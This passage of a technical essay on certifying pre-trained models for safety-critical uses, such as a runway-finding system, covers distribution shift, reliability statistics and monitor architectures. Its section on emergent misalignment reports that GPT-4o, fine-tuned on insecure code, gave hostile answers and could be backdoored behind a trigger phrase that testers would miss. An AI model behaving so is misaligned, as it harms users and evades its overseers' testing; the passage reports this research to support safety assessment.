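*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) compared many measurements as predictors of error under shift. Error on familiar data was the best predictor that needed no shifted data, and error on artificially damaged images added little to it. Error on other naturally shifted datasets predicted better than error on familiar data. A runway team would therefore learn more about the next airport by labelling images from several airports left out of training than by adding noise to its existing images.

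### When a better test score means worse performance

The line can also slope downwards. Suppose a network that uses only runway shape is right for 90 per cent of images from the training airports and 88 per cent from a new airport, while one that uses only grass texture is right for 95 and 40 per cent. A network that uses grass for a random half of the images and shape for the rest scores 92.5 and 64 per cent. Across these three networks, each additional percentage point on the training airports comes with a drop of almost ten points at the new one.

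Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals. They froze ten backbones, trained many linear heads on each, and recorded accuracy throughout training. For nearly every backbone, the heads that did better on familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. The differences between ordinary heads were small, so the researchers also trained heads with a method that forces them to rely on different features. These heads covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the trade-off clearly. The researchers then tested five more datasets and found some degree of inverse correlation in four of them.

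Earlier studies missed the pattern partly because of how they chose models. When Teney and colleagues kept only heads trained for a fixed time and pooled all ten backbones in one plot, the downward slope disappeared. They warn that researchers who select models by accuracy on familiar data will discard the ones that perform best when the data shifts.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the line, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on new data. This happens because large networks ordinarily fit noisy examples by using features irrelevant to the task, which lowers accuracy when those features vary differently in new conditions.

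Most published benchmarks show an upward line, but this may not mean that reversals are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line reflects the benchmarks more than the models. They derived conditions under which a shift can expose a model's reliance on a coincidence in its training data, and a strong upward line should not appear under those conditions. Most leading benchmarks do show one, so they are unsuitable for testing whether a model relies on coincidences.

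Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many patients in the training images already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to detect the tube. It would do well at any hospital where the X-rays were also taken after treatment, but it could miss patients who had not yet been treated. An upward line across several such hospitals would give no evidence about the model's performance on untreated patients.

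Engineers can therefore use the line only after checking whether the familiar data contain a coincidental correlation that might not hold under the new conditions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a better backbone would not correct for it.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Sometimes a model's accuracy on familiar data does not predict its accuracy on new data. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 per cent accuracy on data from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on data from a new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation.

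D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the test data but behave differently elsewhere. The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, may determine which of these models the developer gets. In one of their cases, networks for diagnosing eye disease differed only in their seeds. They scored nearly the same on ordinary test images, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

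Underspecification affects a trained network's certificate only if the network is retrained, which manufacturers do to add airports or fix errors. An unchanged test score does not show that the new network behaves like the old one.

A shared backbone could plausibly reduce the spread, since every product would start from the same features. The evidence for this depends on how much of the network developers retrain. In the tissue experiment by Teney and colleagues, heads trained with different seeds on the same frozen backbone varied little, while backbones trained with different seeds differed much more at the new hospital. These backbones had not been pre-trained on broad data, so the experiment shows only which part of the network the variation comes from. Saxena and colleagues likewise found high agreement between CLIP heads.

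Fine-tuning the whole network can bring the spread back. Teney and colleagues cite McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), who fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times from the same pre-trained weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second.

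Pre-training alone did not make accuracy on Camelyon17 easier to forecast either. Miller and colleagues found that starting from ImageNet features did not strengthen the link between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. Strong data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the variation considerably but did not eliminate it.

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) tried to forecast the benchmark scores of models that developers had made by fine-tuning or merging versions of Qwen 2.5-7B. The best method combined the models' family tree with partial test results. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.719 with the true overall scores, which accounts for about half of the variation. Averaging the scores of a model's relatives gave a correlation of only 0.367, although averaging did better on two difficult benchmarks. The descendants differed in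 training data as well as seeds, so the figures don't isolate underspecification, but they do show that the name of the backbone reveals little about a particular product.

Freezing the backbone makes retrained versions more likely to behave alike. But it also raises the risk of common-cause failure, because all the products then share the random outcome of one pre-training run.

### Forecasting large models from small ones

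A product maker may also want to know how a system will change when the supplier releases a bigger backbone. Well-established scaling laws help language-model developers with part of this question. The laws describe how pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls as the model, its data and its computing budget grow. The loss falls so smoothly that developers can forecast it for a large model from much smaller ones.

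Users care about tasks, and there the pattern is less regular. A downstream scaling law tries to predict a task score *y* from the loss *x*, for example with the formula

*y* = *a* × exp(*c* × *x*) + *b*

where researchers fit *a*, *b* and *c* to the results of small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

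Small changes in an experiment could also change the trend. In one comparison, the text used to measure the loss affected which of two training datasets looked better. Performance on a test of common-sense questions followed a clear trend with scale in one study but went up and down in another, even though both used models trained on the same corpus. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

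Lourie and colleagues caution that their conclusion applies to current practice and that better measurement might make more tasks predictable. A task can also look irregular because the models being compared have losses that are too similar. One task seemed to have no trend in a study of models with a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared in a study with a wider range.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) still describes the results for downstream tasks as mixed. More encouragingly, it reports that pre-training loss corresponds closely to capability across changes in model size, architecture and training settings, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. That condition matters to a buyer because suppliers often improve the next backbone by adding new data, and the old relationship between loss and task performance may then no longer apply. Even a reliable scaling law forecasts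 only a score on a task, not which inputs the larger model will get wrong.

### Which questions a language model will get wrong

If a language model failed only on hard questions, engineers could restrict it to easy ones, much as they would restrict a detector that fails in fog to clear weather. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested whether there are questions easy enough for models to answer reliably. It compared the errors of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models with human expectations of difficulty on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and the reformatting of information.

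The models failed more often on questions that people find hard, but none had a range of easy questions that it answered without error. Larger and more heavily trained models improved mostly on the harder questions, and they were less likely to decline to answer. Later models often gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier ones might have avoided. These models are now several generations old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such tasks. The result still matters for certification because the models became more accurate overall without gaining a range of questions on which people could rely on them.

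Difficulty for humans may be the wrong measure. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated each question on 18 scales, including how much reasoning and what kinds of knowledge it requires. A language model does the rating from written instructions, which makes it practical to rate thousands of questions. The researchers then compared the ratings with the results of 15 language models on 63 tasks and trained a predictor for each model. The predictor uses a new question's ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer it correctly.

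For well-known models such as GPT-4o, these predictions were right about 88 per cent of the time. They also beat predictors based on a language model's embeddings of the question, especially on tasks and benchmarks that the predictor had not been trained on. This is the closest existing work to what premise 3 requires, since it forecasts individual successes and gives reasons that a person can inspect. However, 88 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because if a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, a predictor that always predicts success is right 80 per cent of the time. The method would also need new scales to rate the demands of a camera image.

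Forecasts of whole-dataset scores have become quite accurate for language models. *Operadic consistency* (2026) predicts a model's accuracy from how consistent its answers are on questions that combine several steps. The paper tested twelve models on four datasets, each time fitting a line to eleven models and predicting the twelfth's accuracy. The average error was 3.0 percentage points, and the largest was 13.1. Fitting the line requires labelled answers for the eleven models on the same dataset, though not for the twelfth, so an engineer with an entirely new kind of question would have no line to predict from.

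### Narrow training with distant effects

All these forecasts assume that changing a model for one task has limited effects on others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a programming request with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

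Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer-security class, so the flawed code alone was not responsible. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave harmful answers only when that phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

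This is a more serious problem for a safety case than the feature distortion Kumar and colleagues described. Distortion makes a model worse at its own task in unfamiliar conditions, and a tester knows roughly where to look. Here the model was trained on a coding task, but its behaviour changed in conversations about other subjects, so a developer who checked only the intended task would have missed the change.

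Later work suggests that different kinds of harmful training data change the same thing in a model. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal features before and after harmful fine-tuning and found that they differed largely along one direction in the space of features. Removing that direction from models fine-tuned on other harmful datasets also made their harmful answers much rarer.

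*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a feature associated with morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. The feature's activity distinguished misaligned models from normal ones. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

If such directions exist before fine-tuning, developers might use them to anticipate its effects. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Persona Vectors*. They identified directions for traits such as malice, flattery and making up facts, then measured, before any fine-tuning, how far a set of training examples would push a model along each one. This measurement helped to predict which datasets would change the model's character, and it flagged individual examples responsible.

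This supports premise 3, because a property of the pre-trained representation helped to forecast behaviour far from the training task. But researchers chose which traits to measure after learning what could go wrong, and the method would not have warned them of a trait whose direction nobody had computed. The experiments also concern character traits of chat models, such as malice, which have no obvious counterpart in a vision backbone that locates runways. The comparable question for such a backbone is whether fine-tuning on new airports changes its response to something apparently unrelated, such as rain.

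### An average and a single case

An accurate forecast of a benchmark score can hide a group of inputs that shows the opposite trend. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. For one task, they trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using images from several collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from another. Across the models, accuracy on the familiar collections and accuracy on the new one had a correlation of 0.86, so the first appeared to be a dependable predictor of the second.

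They then used an algorithm to select images for which the correlation was as low as possible. It found 55,000 images, 77 per cent of the total, with a correlation of −0.60, so models with better scores on familiar data tended to do worse on these images. A hospital that chose the model with the best test score would therefore have tended to get a worse model for most of these patients.

An algorithm that searches for a reversed line might find one by chance, so the researchers selected the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random selections of images still showed the upward line, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation. Certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were also more common in the selected X-rays (68 per cent) than in the full set (61 per cent). The size of the reversed group varied greatly between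 datasets. It was only 6 per cent in a collection of sketches, so the X-ray result is an extreme case.

Finding these groups required hundreds of trained models and labels for the shifted data. Engineers preparing for a new airport have neither, so they could know the average error rate to within a percentage point without knowing that one type of runway surface accounts for most of the errors.

An error of one percentage point is large when failures are rare. If a forecast puts a system's accuracy at 99 per cent and may be off by one point, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. That forecast is excellent by the standards of the research literature, but it can't distinguish a system that almost never fails from one that fails twice as often as expected.

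Single failures are also hard to forecast when they are rare, because even a fairly accurate predictor can give mostly false warnings. Suppose a runway finder fails on 100 of 10,000 images, and a predictor correctly identifies 88 per cent of the failures and 88 per cent of the successes. It flags 88 failures and misses 12, but it also flags 1,188 of the 9,900 images on which the finder succeeds, so only about 7 per cent of its warnings are correct. A predictor that never gave a warning would be right 99 per cent of the time but miss every failure.

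## How rare failures must be and how that can be shown

Premise 4 requires a forecast strong enough to meet a safety requirement. Published forecasts of accuracy are often wrong by a percentage point or more, an error far too large for the aviation targets. Engineers can try to close this gap with more testing, with evidence gathered before the tests, or with a design that gives the model an easier target.

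### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a runway finder completes *n* approaches without a failure. If it fails at random on a share *p* of approaches, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the run must be so long that a system with rate *p* would complete it only 5 per cent of the time. The value of e^(−*np*) falls to 0.05 when *np* is 2.996, so

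*n* ≈ 3/*p*

To show that the finder fails less than once in a thousand approaches, its makers need about 3,000 approaches without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4,740 approaches in all. The same rule works for hours of operation. The table applies it to the aviation targets for a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity of the failure condition | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
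|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Good systems can fail this test. A finder ten times more reliable than the target requires still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once during the run, so its makers should plan a longer one.

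The calculation also assumes that the test approaches are a representative sample of those flown in service and that the system stays the same throughout. Retraining the network produces a new system, so the count restarts at zero. The 1,200 images from one approach don't count as 1,200 independent trials either, because one patch of glare may spoil them all.

For the easier targets, then, a developer can show that failures are rare enough by testing the finished system, without a theory of why its features transfer. Pre-training may help the system pass, but it doesn't replace the test as evidence.

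### Why testing can't reach the highest targets

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing the strictest reliability targets would require in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

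Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli re-analysed, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

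Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a system has run without failure. An observer who starts with no opinion about the system and sees it work for 1,000 hours should give even odds that it will work for another 1,000. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would therefore need to see it work for a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the target is not excessive, because even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure.

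The same difficulty arises for cars at a lower level of reliability. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, that self-driving cars would need millions or even billions of test miles to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its maker would need 275 million test miles without a death. Strigini equates this to 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour for 12.5 years.

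Simulation makes it practical to run enough tests. If a computer can simulate an approach in one second, 1,000 computers can simulate three billion approaches in five weeks. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers could verify very high reliability in a system that receives inputs rarely and processes them quickly. But simulated tests show only how the finder behaves in the simulator. If one real approach in a million involves something the simulator leaves out, such as a reflection from a flooded field, the tests give no information about how the finder would handle it. The simulator's realism must therefore be proved to the same one-in-a-billion standard.

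Standards bodies have known about this limit for decades. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its top integrity level, but also recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini quote an aviation software standard that sets no numerical limit on software errors because its drafters found no method of estimating them that they could trust. Aviation relies instead on evidence of disciplined development, which is hard to provide for a trained network.

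### Whether pre-training can count as prior evidence

If a pre-trained backbone has worked well in many earlier products, that record seems to be useful evidence about a new system built on it. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. Before the test, an assessor writes down how likely each possible failure rate seems, which is called the prior, and then updates it with the results. The prior must cover all possible failure rates, and its shape is mostly guesswork. When a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on that shape.

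Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor commits to one statement, that with confidence *θ* the failure rate is no higher than some value *ε*. Many curves fit the statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. For a clean run, that worst case has two possibilities. With probability *θ* the failure rate is exactly *ε*, and otherwise it is just above the limit *p* that the assessor hopes to rule out. A clean run makes the second possibility less likely, and the number of trials needed for 95 per cent confidence is

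*n* ≈ (ln 19 − ln(*θ*/(1 − *θ*))) / (*p* − *ε*)

The 19 comes from the desired odds of 95 to 5. Suppose the makers of the runway finder want to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 approaches, and before the test they are 90 per cent confident that it is at most one in 100,000. The logarithms are 2.944 and 2.197, so they need

(2.944 − 2.197) / (0.001 − 0.00001) ≈ 755

failure-free approaches instead of about 3,000. The saving depends on the prior confidence:

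| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free approaches needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,190 |
| 50% | 2,970 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 94% | 195 |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to tests with occasional failures and gives the equivalent figures for cars. A company that is already 90 per cent confident that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If it is only 10 per cent confident, it needs 476 million.

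*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that a strong enough prior could reduce road testing to a feasible amount. This is true for moderate targets, but when the target is strict, nearly all the confidence must come from the prior. To cut the testing a hundredfold, the assessor must start with about 94.9 per cent confidence, and the test adds only the last tenth of a percentage point. Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that, with ordinary Bayesian methods, an assessor can be very confident after a short test only if they were very confident before it.

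Under conservative Bayesian inference, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than *ε*, the upper limit that the prior places on the failure rate. This is a further problem for priors based on pre-training, because a useful prior has to concern rates well below the target, and most of the evidence that pre-trained features transfer well concerns error rates measured in per cent. For example, benchmark results might justify 90 per cent confidence that a new runway finder is wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of approaches. That prior is no help in showing that the system meets a target of one in a thousand, because the true rate could still be, say, one in 500, and the method has to assume the worst case the prior allows.

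A record of earlier products could supply a prior of the right size. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* projects, and the assessor had no opinion of it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Eight successes out of eight would therefore justify 90 per cent confidence. In the runway example, however, a product counts as a success only if its failure rate is at most one in 100,000, and confirming that takes about 300,000 approaches without a failure for each earlier product. A backbone in wide commercial use might accumulate such a record, but a newly released one would not have it yet.

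The record of earlier products also has to be relevant to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the new product may not belong in the same class as the old ones, and that software engineering has no convincing measure of how similar two products are. For example, the record of eight runway finders for daylight cameras is weak evidence about a ninth for infrared. Developers can compare where the images of two tasks lie in a backbone's feature space, which is more than conventional software allows, but the theory of transfer includes examples in which two tasks have matching features and different correct answers.

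Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose building the prior from development work, such as mathematical limits on a network's error and proofs that small changes to an image leave the output unchanged. The method assumes that the network is frozen and the environment doesn't change, and they list both assumptions among the open problems. For the cars, Zhao, Robu and colleagues base the 90 per cent mainly on something other than the learned features, such as a simple safety channel that contains no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means, so the prior concerns the whole system's design.

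### Giving part of the target to other components

One common design has three parts, sometimes called the doer, the checker and the fallback. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe it for a self-driving car in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. A learned channel proposes the car's next action. A monitor approves the proposal, rejects it, or switches to a fallback that brings the car to a low-risk state.

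In the landing system, the monitor could compare the camera's position with satellite navigation and a radio altimeter, and the fallback could be a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again. Suppose the requirement allows one dangerous outcome in a million approaches, and that:

- the runway finder gives a wrong position once in 1,000 approaches;
- the monitor misses one wrong position in 2,000;
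- a go-around ends badly once in 10,000 attempts.

An undetected wrong position then occurs on 0.001 × 0.0005 of approaches, or five in 10 million. A detected wrong position followed by a failed go-around occurs on about 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in 10 million. Excluding go-arounds triggered by false alarms, the total is six in 10 million, which meets the requirement even though the network alone fails a thousand times more often than the requirement allows.

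This calculation is hard to support with evidence. The monitor's figure applies to the errors the finder really makes, and showing it by failure-free testing would take about 6,000 of them. At one error per 1,000 approaches, that means six million approaches, the same number needed to test the finder and monitor together as a single unit. The split saves testing only if engineers can establish the monitor's reliability some other way. They can deliberately feed it wrong positions, if they know what realistic errors look like, or keep it simple enough to analyse completely, which is feasible for a comparison of two altitudes.

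Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby developed a way to account for that simplicity in the calculation. They multiply the failure rate of the complex channel by the probability that the simple channel contains any dangerous fault. If the finder fails once in 1,000 approaches and assessors see a 1 per cent chance that the simple channel is faulty, the result is one in 100,000. Assessors don't need to know whether the two channels tend to fail on the same inputs, because a channel without faults doesn't fail on any input. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* calls the calculation pure arithmetic that any engineer can do, but the 1 per cent figure is a matter of judgement.

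Regulators have sometimes ruled out relying on software alone for safety. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. If a system must be more reliable than that, separate safety mechanisms have to make up the difference.

### From an aircraft requirement to a model requirement

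Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a neural network's performance requirement from a system safety requirement. The example system warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. Because the pilots also watch for signs, a malfunction counts as minor, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides that limit among the parts that could cause the malfunction, which allows the sign detector to miss at most two signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

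The detector has time to examine 12 images of each sign, and it confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore misses a sign only if the network misses it in seven or more images. If the network misses each image with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is about five in 100,000, which is within the limit. The highest miss rate per image that meets the limit is 0.124.

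So a system can meet a requirement of two missed signs in 10,000 with a network that overlooks one image in ten, a rate that a pre-trained backbone could plausibly achieve. But the improvement depends entirely on the assumption that misses are independent. If the network instead misses every image of faded signs and no others, and one sign in ten is faded, its score per image is the same but the system overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

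Pai acknowledges that successive images from one camera aren't independent, but says engineers may assume independence when setting the network's requirement if they then test the system on realistic image sequences. This is reasonable for a minor failure condition, since by the 3/*p* rule about 15,000 taxi operations without a missed sign would verify the limit directly. The method is less helpful for a catastrophic condition, where no direct test is possible and the argument would depend entirely on the independence assumption. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work and says this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

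### The model as an assistant

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, extend the same reasoning to vehicles and robots that use foundation models. In their proposed Foundation Model Assurance Stack, the model helps turn camera and sensor data into an explicit description of the objects in a scene, their positions and their relations, but is not the trusted core of the system. A written contract defines what each entry in the description means, how uncertain it is and under which conditions it holds. The perception component must report "unknown" when those conditions fail. Planning, testing and formal proofs then use this description, which people can inspect. In operation, a monitor watches the learned controller, and a verified safe controller takes over if something goes wrong.

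Zheng and colleagues present this as a research agenda and name the accuracy of the description as one of the open problems, probably the hardest. If the model leaves a parked fuel truck out of the description, every later check will miss the truck too. Only a sensor that bypasses the model can reveal the mistake. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) met a similar limit in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, where they placed an external observer around conversational systems for therapy and schools. They claim no absolute guarantee, partly because the observer can misjudge the state of the conversation.

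DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, considers current assurance methods inadequate for robots that take orders in ordinary language and carry them out in open surroundings. It is seeking better methods through its SAFRON programme, whose call for proposals closed in January 2025. The work is still under way.

Supporters of this architecture can concede much of the case against premises 3 and 4 and still hope for a certificate. In their view, the model adds capability, while the safety argument depends on the rest of the system. A better backbone lets the aircraft land at more airports and go around less often, and if it fails in an unforeseen way, the monitor and the fallback contain the damage. Certification, they think, therefore requires only a rough upper limit on how often the model fails, rather than a precise forecast of its failures, and ordinary testing can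 supply that limit.

Using a monitor to switch the system to a safe state is the most promising route to certification for a system built on a pre-trained model, provided two conditions hold. First, the system must be able to reach a safe state at any moment. An aircraft can do this for most of an approach, but a robot lifting a patient can't. Second, the monitor needs its own source of information. An altimeter can reveal an error in altitude, but it's no help in distinguishing a child from a bin at the roadside. The monitor for a task like that will often be another learned model, quite possibly with the same backbone, so it could make the same mistakes.

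### Two channels with one backbone

Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the system fails only if both do. If their failures are independent, the system fails once in a million demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. The system then fails at least

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

of the time, or once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times more often. The coincidences between unrelated failures add less than one in a million. Even if only 1 per cent of failures had a shared cause, joint failures would be about 11 times as common as independence implies. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, since the shared cause would disable it too.

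Butler and Finelli show how much the estimated failure rate depends on assuming that errors are independent. They consider three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on the result. Each version is wrong once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

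Testing can't easily settle which figure is right. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that their versions were independent.

Where researchers have been able to measure joint failures, they have found too many for the failures to be independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who collected 27 separately written versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so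 when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. For example, a runway in low sun is hard for any camera system.

Different people wrote those programs, whereas two heads on one frozen backbone receive the same features and tend to share mistakes, as Saxena and colleagues found with CLIP. A monitor that uses the same features as the finder can still catch some of its errors, but a safety case should not multiply the two failure rates as if the failures were independent.

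The same mechanism works across companies. A backbone's pre-training images might include hardly any runways with a new type of edge light, and the backbone might give those runways almost the same features as a lit road. Several manufacturers could add their own heads, cameras and test programmes without noticing the flaw, because none of their airports has the new lights yet. When airports begin to install them, products from every manufacturer would start to fail within the same few months. Fine-tuning the backbone would help a manufacturer only if its own images happened to include the lights.

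Failures that happen together can do more harm than the same number spread over time. A single go-around is routine, but if every aircraft approaching a busy airport on a dark evening goes around, air traffic controllers face a situation that an analysis of one aircraft does not cover. The average failure rate per approach may still be within its limit.

### What shared experience is worth

Operating experience also accumulates faster with a widely used backbone, which is a serious argument in its favour. A fault that occurs once in a million flight hours would take more than three years on average to cause its first incident in a fleet of 100 aircraft flying a total of 300,000 hours a year. If 20 such fleets use the same backbone, the average wait falls to about two months. If investigators then find the cause and warn every operator at once, one incident is enough to protect all 20 fleets.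 If each fleet used a different backbone with its own rare fault, each would have to discover its fault separately.

The benefit of having many installations is greatest for faults that a single operator is unlikely to see in a lifetime. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Across ten thousand installations, such a fault would cause an error about twice a year.

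Experience can also support a gradual expansion of service. In his slides *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, Rushby observes that a new aircraft type enters service with only a few aircraft, so the first six months require far less evidence than the whole future fleet will, and flight tests can provide it. The record of those six months then supports the next six, with more aircraft, and the operator can ground the fleet if a problem appears. The mathematics behind this requires more than 90 per cent confidence at the outset that the system has no faults. Developers of conventional software may be able to justify that confidence from their development process, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify it for a large neural network, whose test scores already show that it makes errors.

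Pooling experience between products is useful only if they use the backbone in similar ways. A million hours in cars give little evidence about landing aircraft, because the backbone has processed different scenes and passed its features to a different head. The fleets must also report their failures in enough detail. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily. They found that records which count failures without distinguishing the two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Good records take work to produce, because when a car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct whether it would have hit anything otherwise.

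Littlewood and Strigini warn that trying to fix one fault may introduce another, and that only a long period of failure-free operation can show that it did not. A supplier who retrains a backbone to recognise the new runway lights also changes its response to everything else, perhaps only slightly. Each manufacturer must then choose between the old version, which has a long record but a known fault, and the new version, which has no known fault but no long record.

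When several products share a backbone, the extra experience can therefore outweigh the shared risk, provided that operators report failures quickly and have a fallback while they wait for a repair. The case for sharing is weaker when two channels within one product use the same backbone, because the second channel adds little experience and provides much less protection than intended.

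## Inspecting and monitoring the representation

A monitor that shares a backbone with the system it checks may share that system's mistakes, but engineers can also inspect the backbone itself. Before certification, they can examine which features the network relies on, and during an approach they can check that those features are present. Either check might reveal a problem that doesn't show up in a test score. Valentin and colleagues tried both on their runway finder, partly because EASA's guidance calls for monitoring a network's internal representation as well as its inputs and outputs.

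### Splitting the features into atoms

The 384 numbers that the backbone computes for an image patch have no clear individual meanings. No single number stands for tarmac or blue sky. According to a widely used theory, such networks represent a concept as a direction in feature space, so the embedding of a patch is a sum of directions in different amounts:

*z* = *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … + *x*₅₁₂*d*₅₁₂

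Valentin and colleagues call each direction *d* an atom. A patch contains only a few concepts, so nearly all of its amounts *x* should be zero. Sparse dictionary learning searches for a set of atoms that can rebuild every embedding using only a few atoms for each. The researchers' algorithm alternates between picking up to eight atoms to approximate each embedding, with the atoms held fixed, and adjusting the atoms to reduce the remaining error. With 512 atoms, it reproduced over 90 per cent of the variation in the embeddings.

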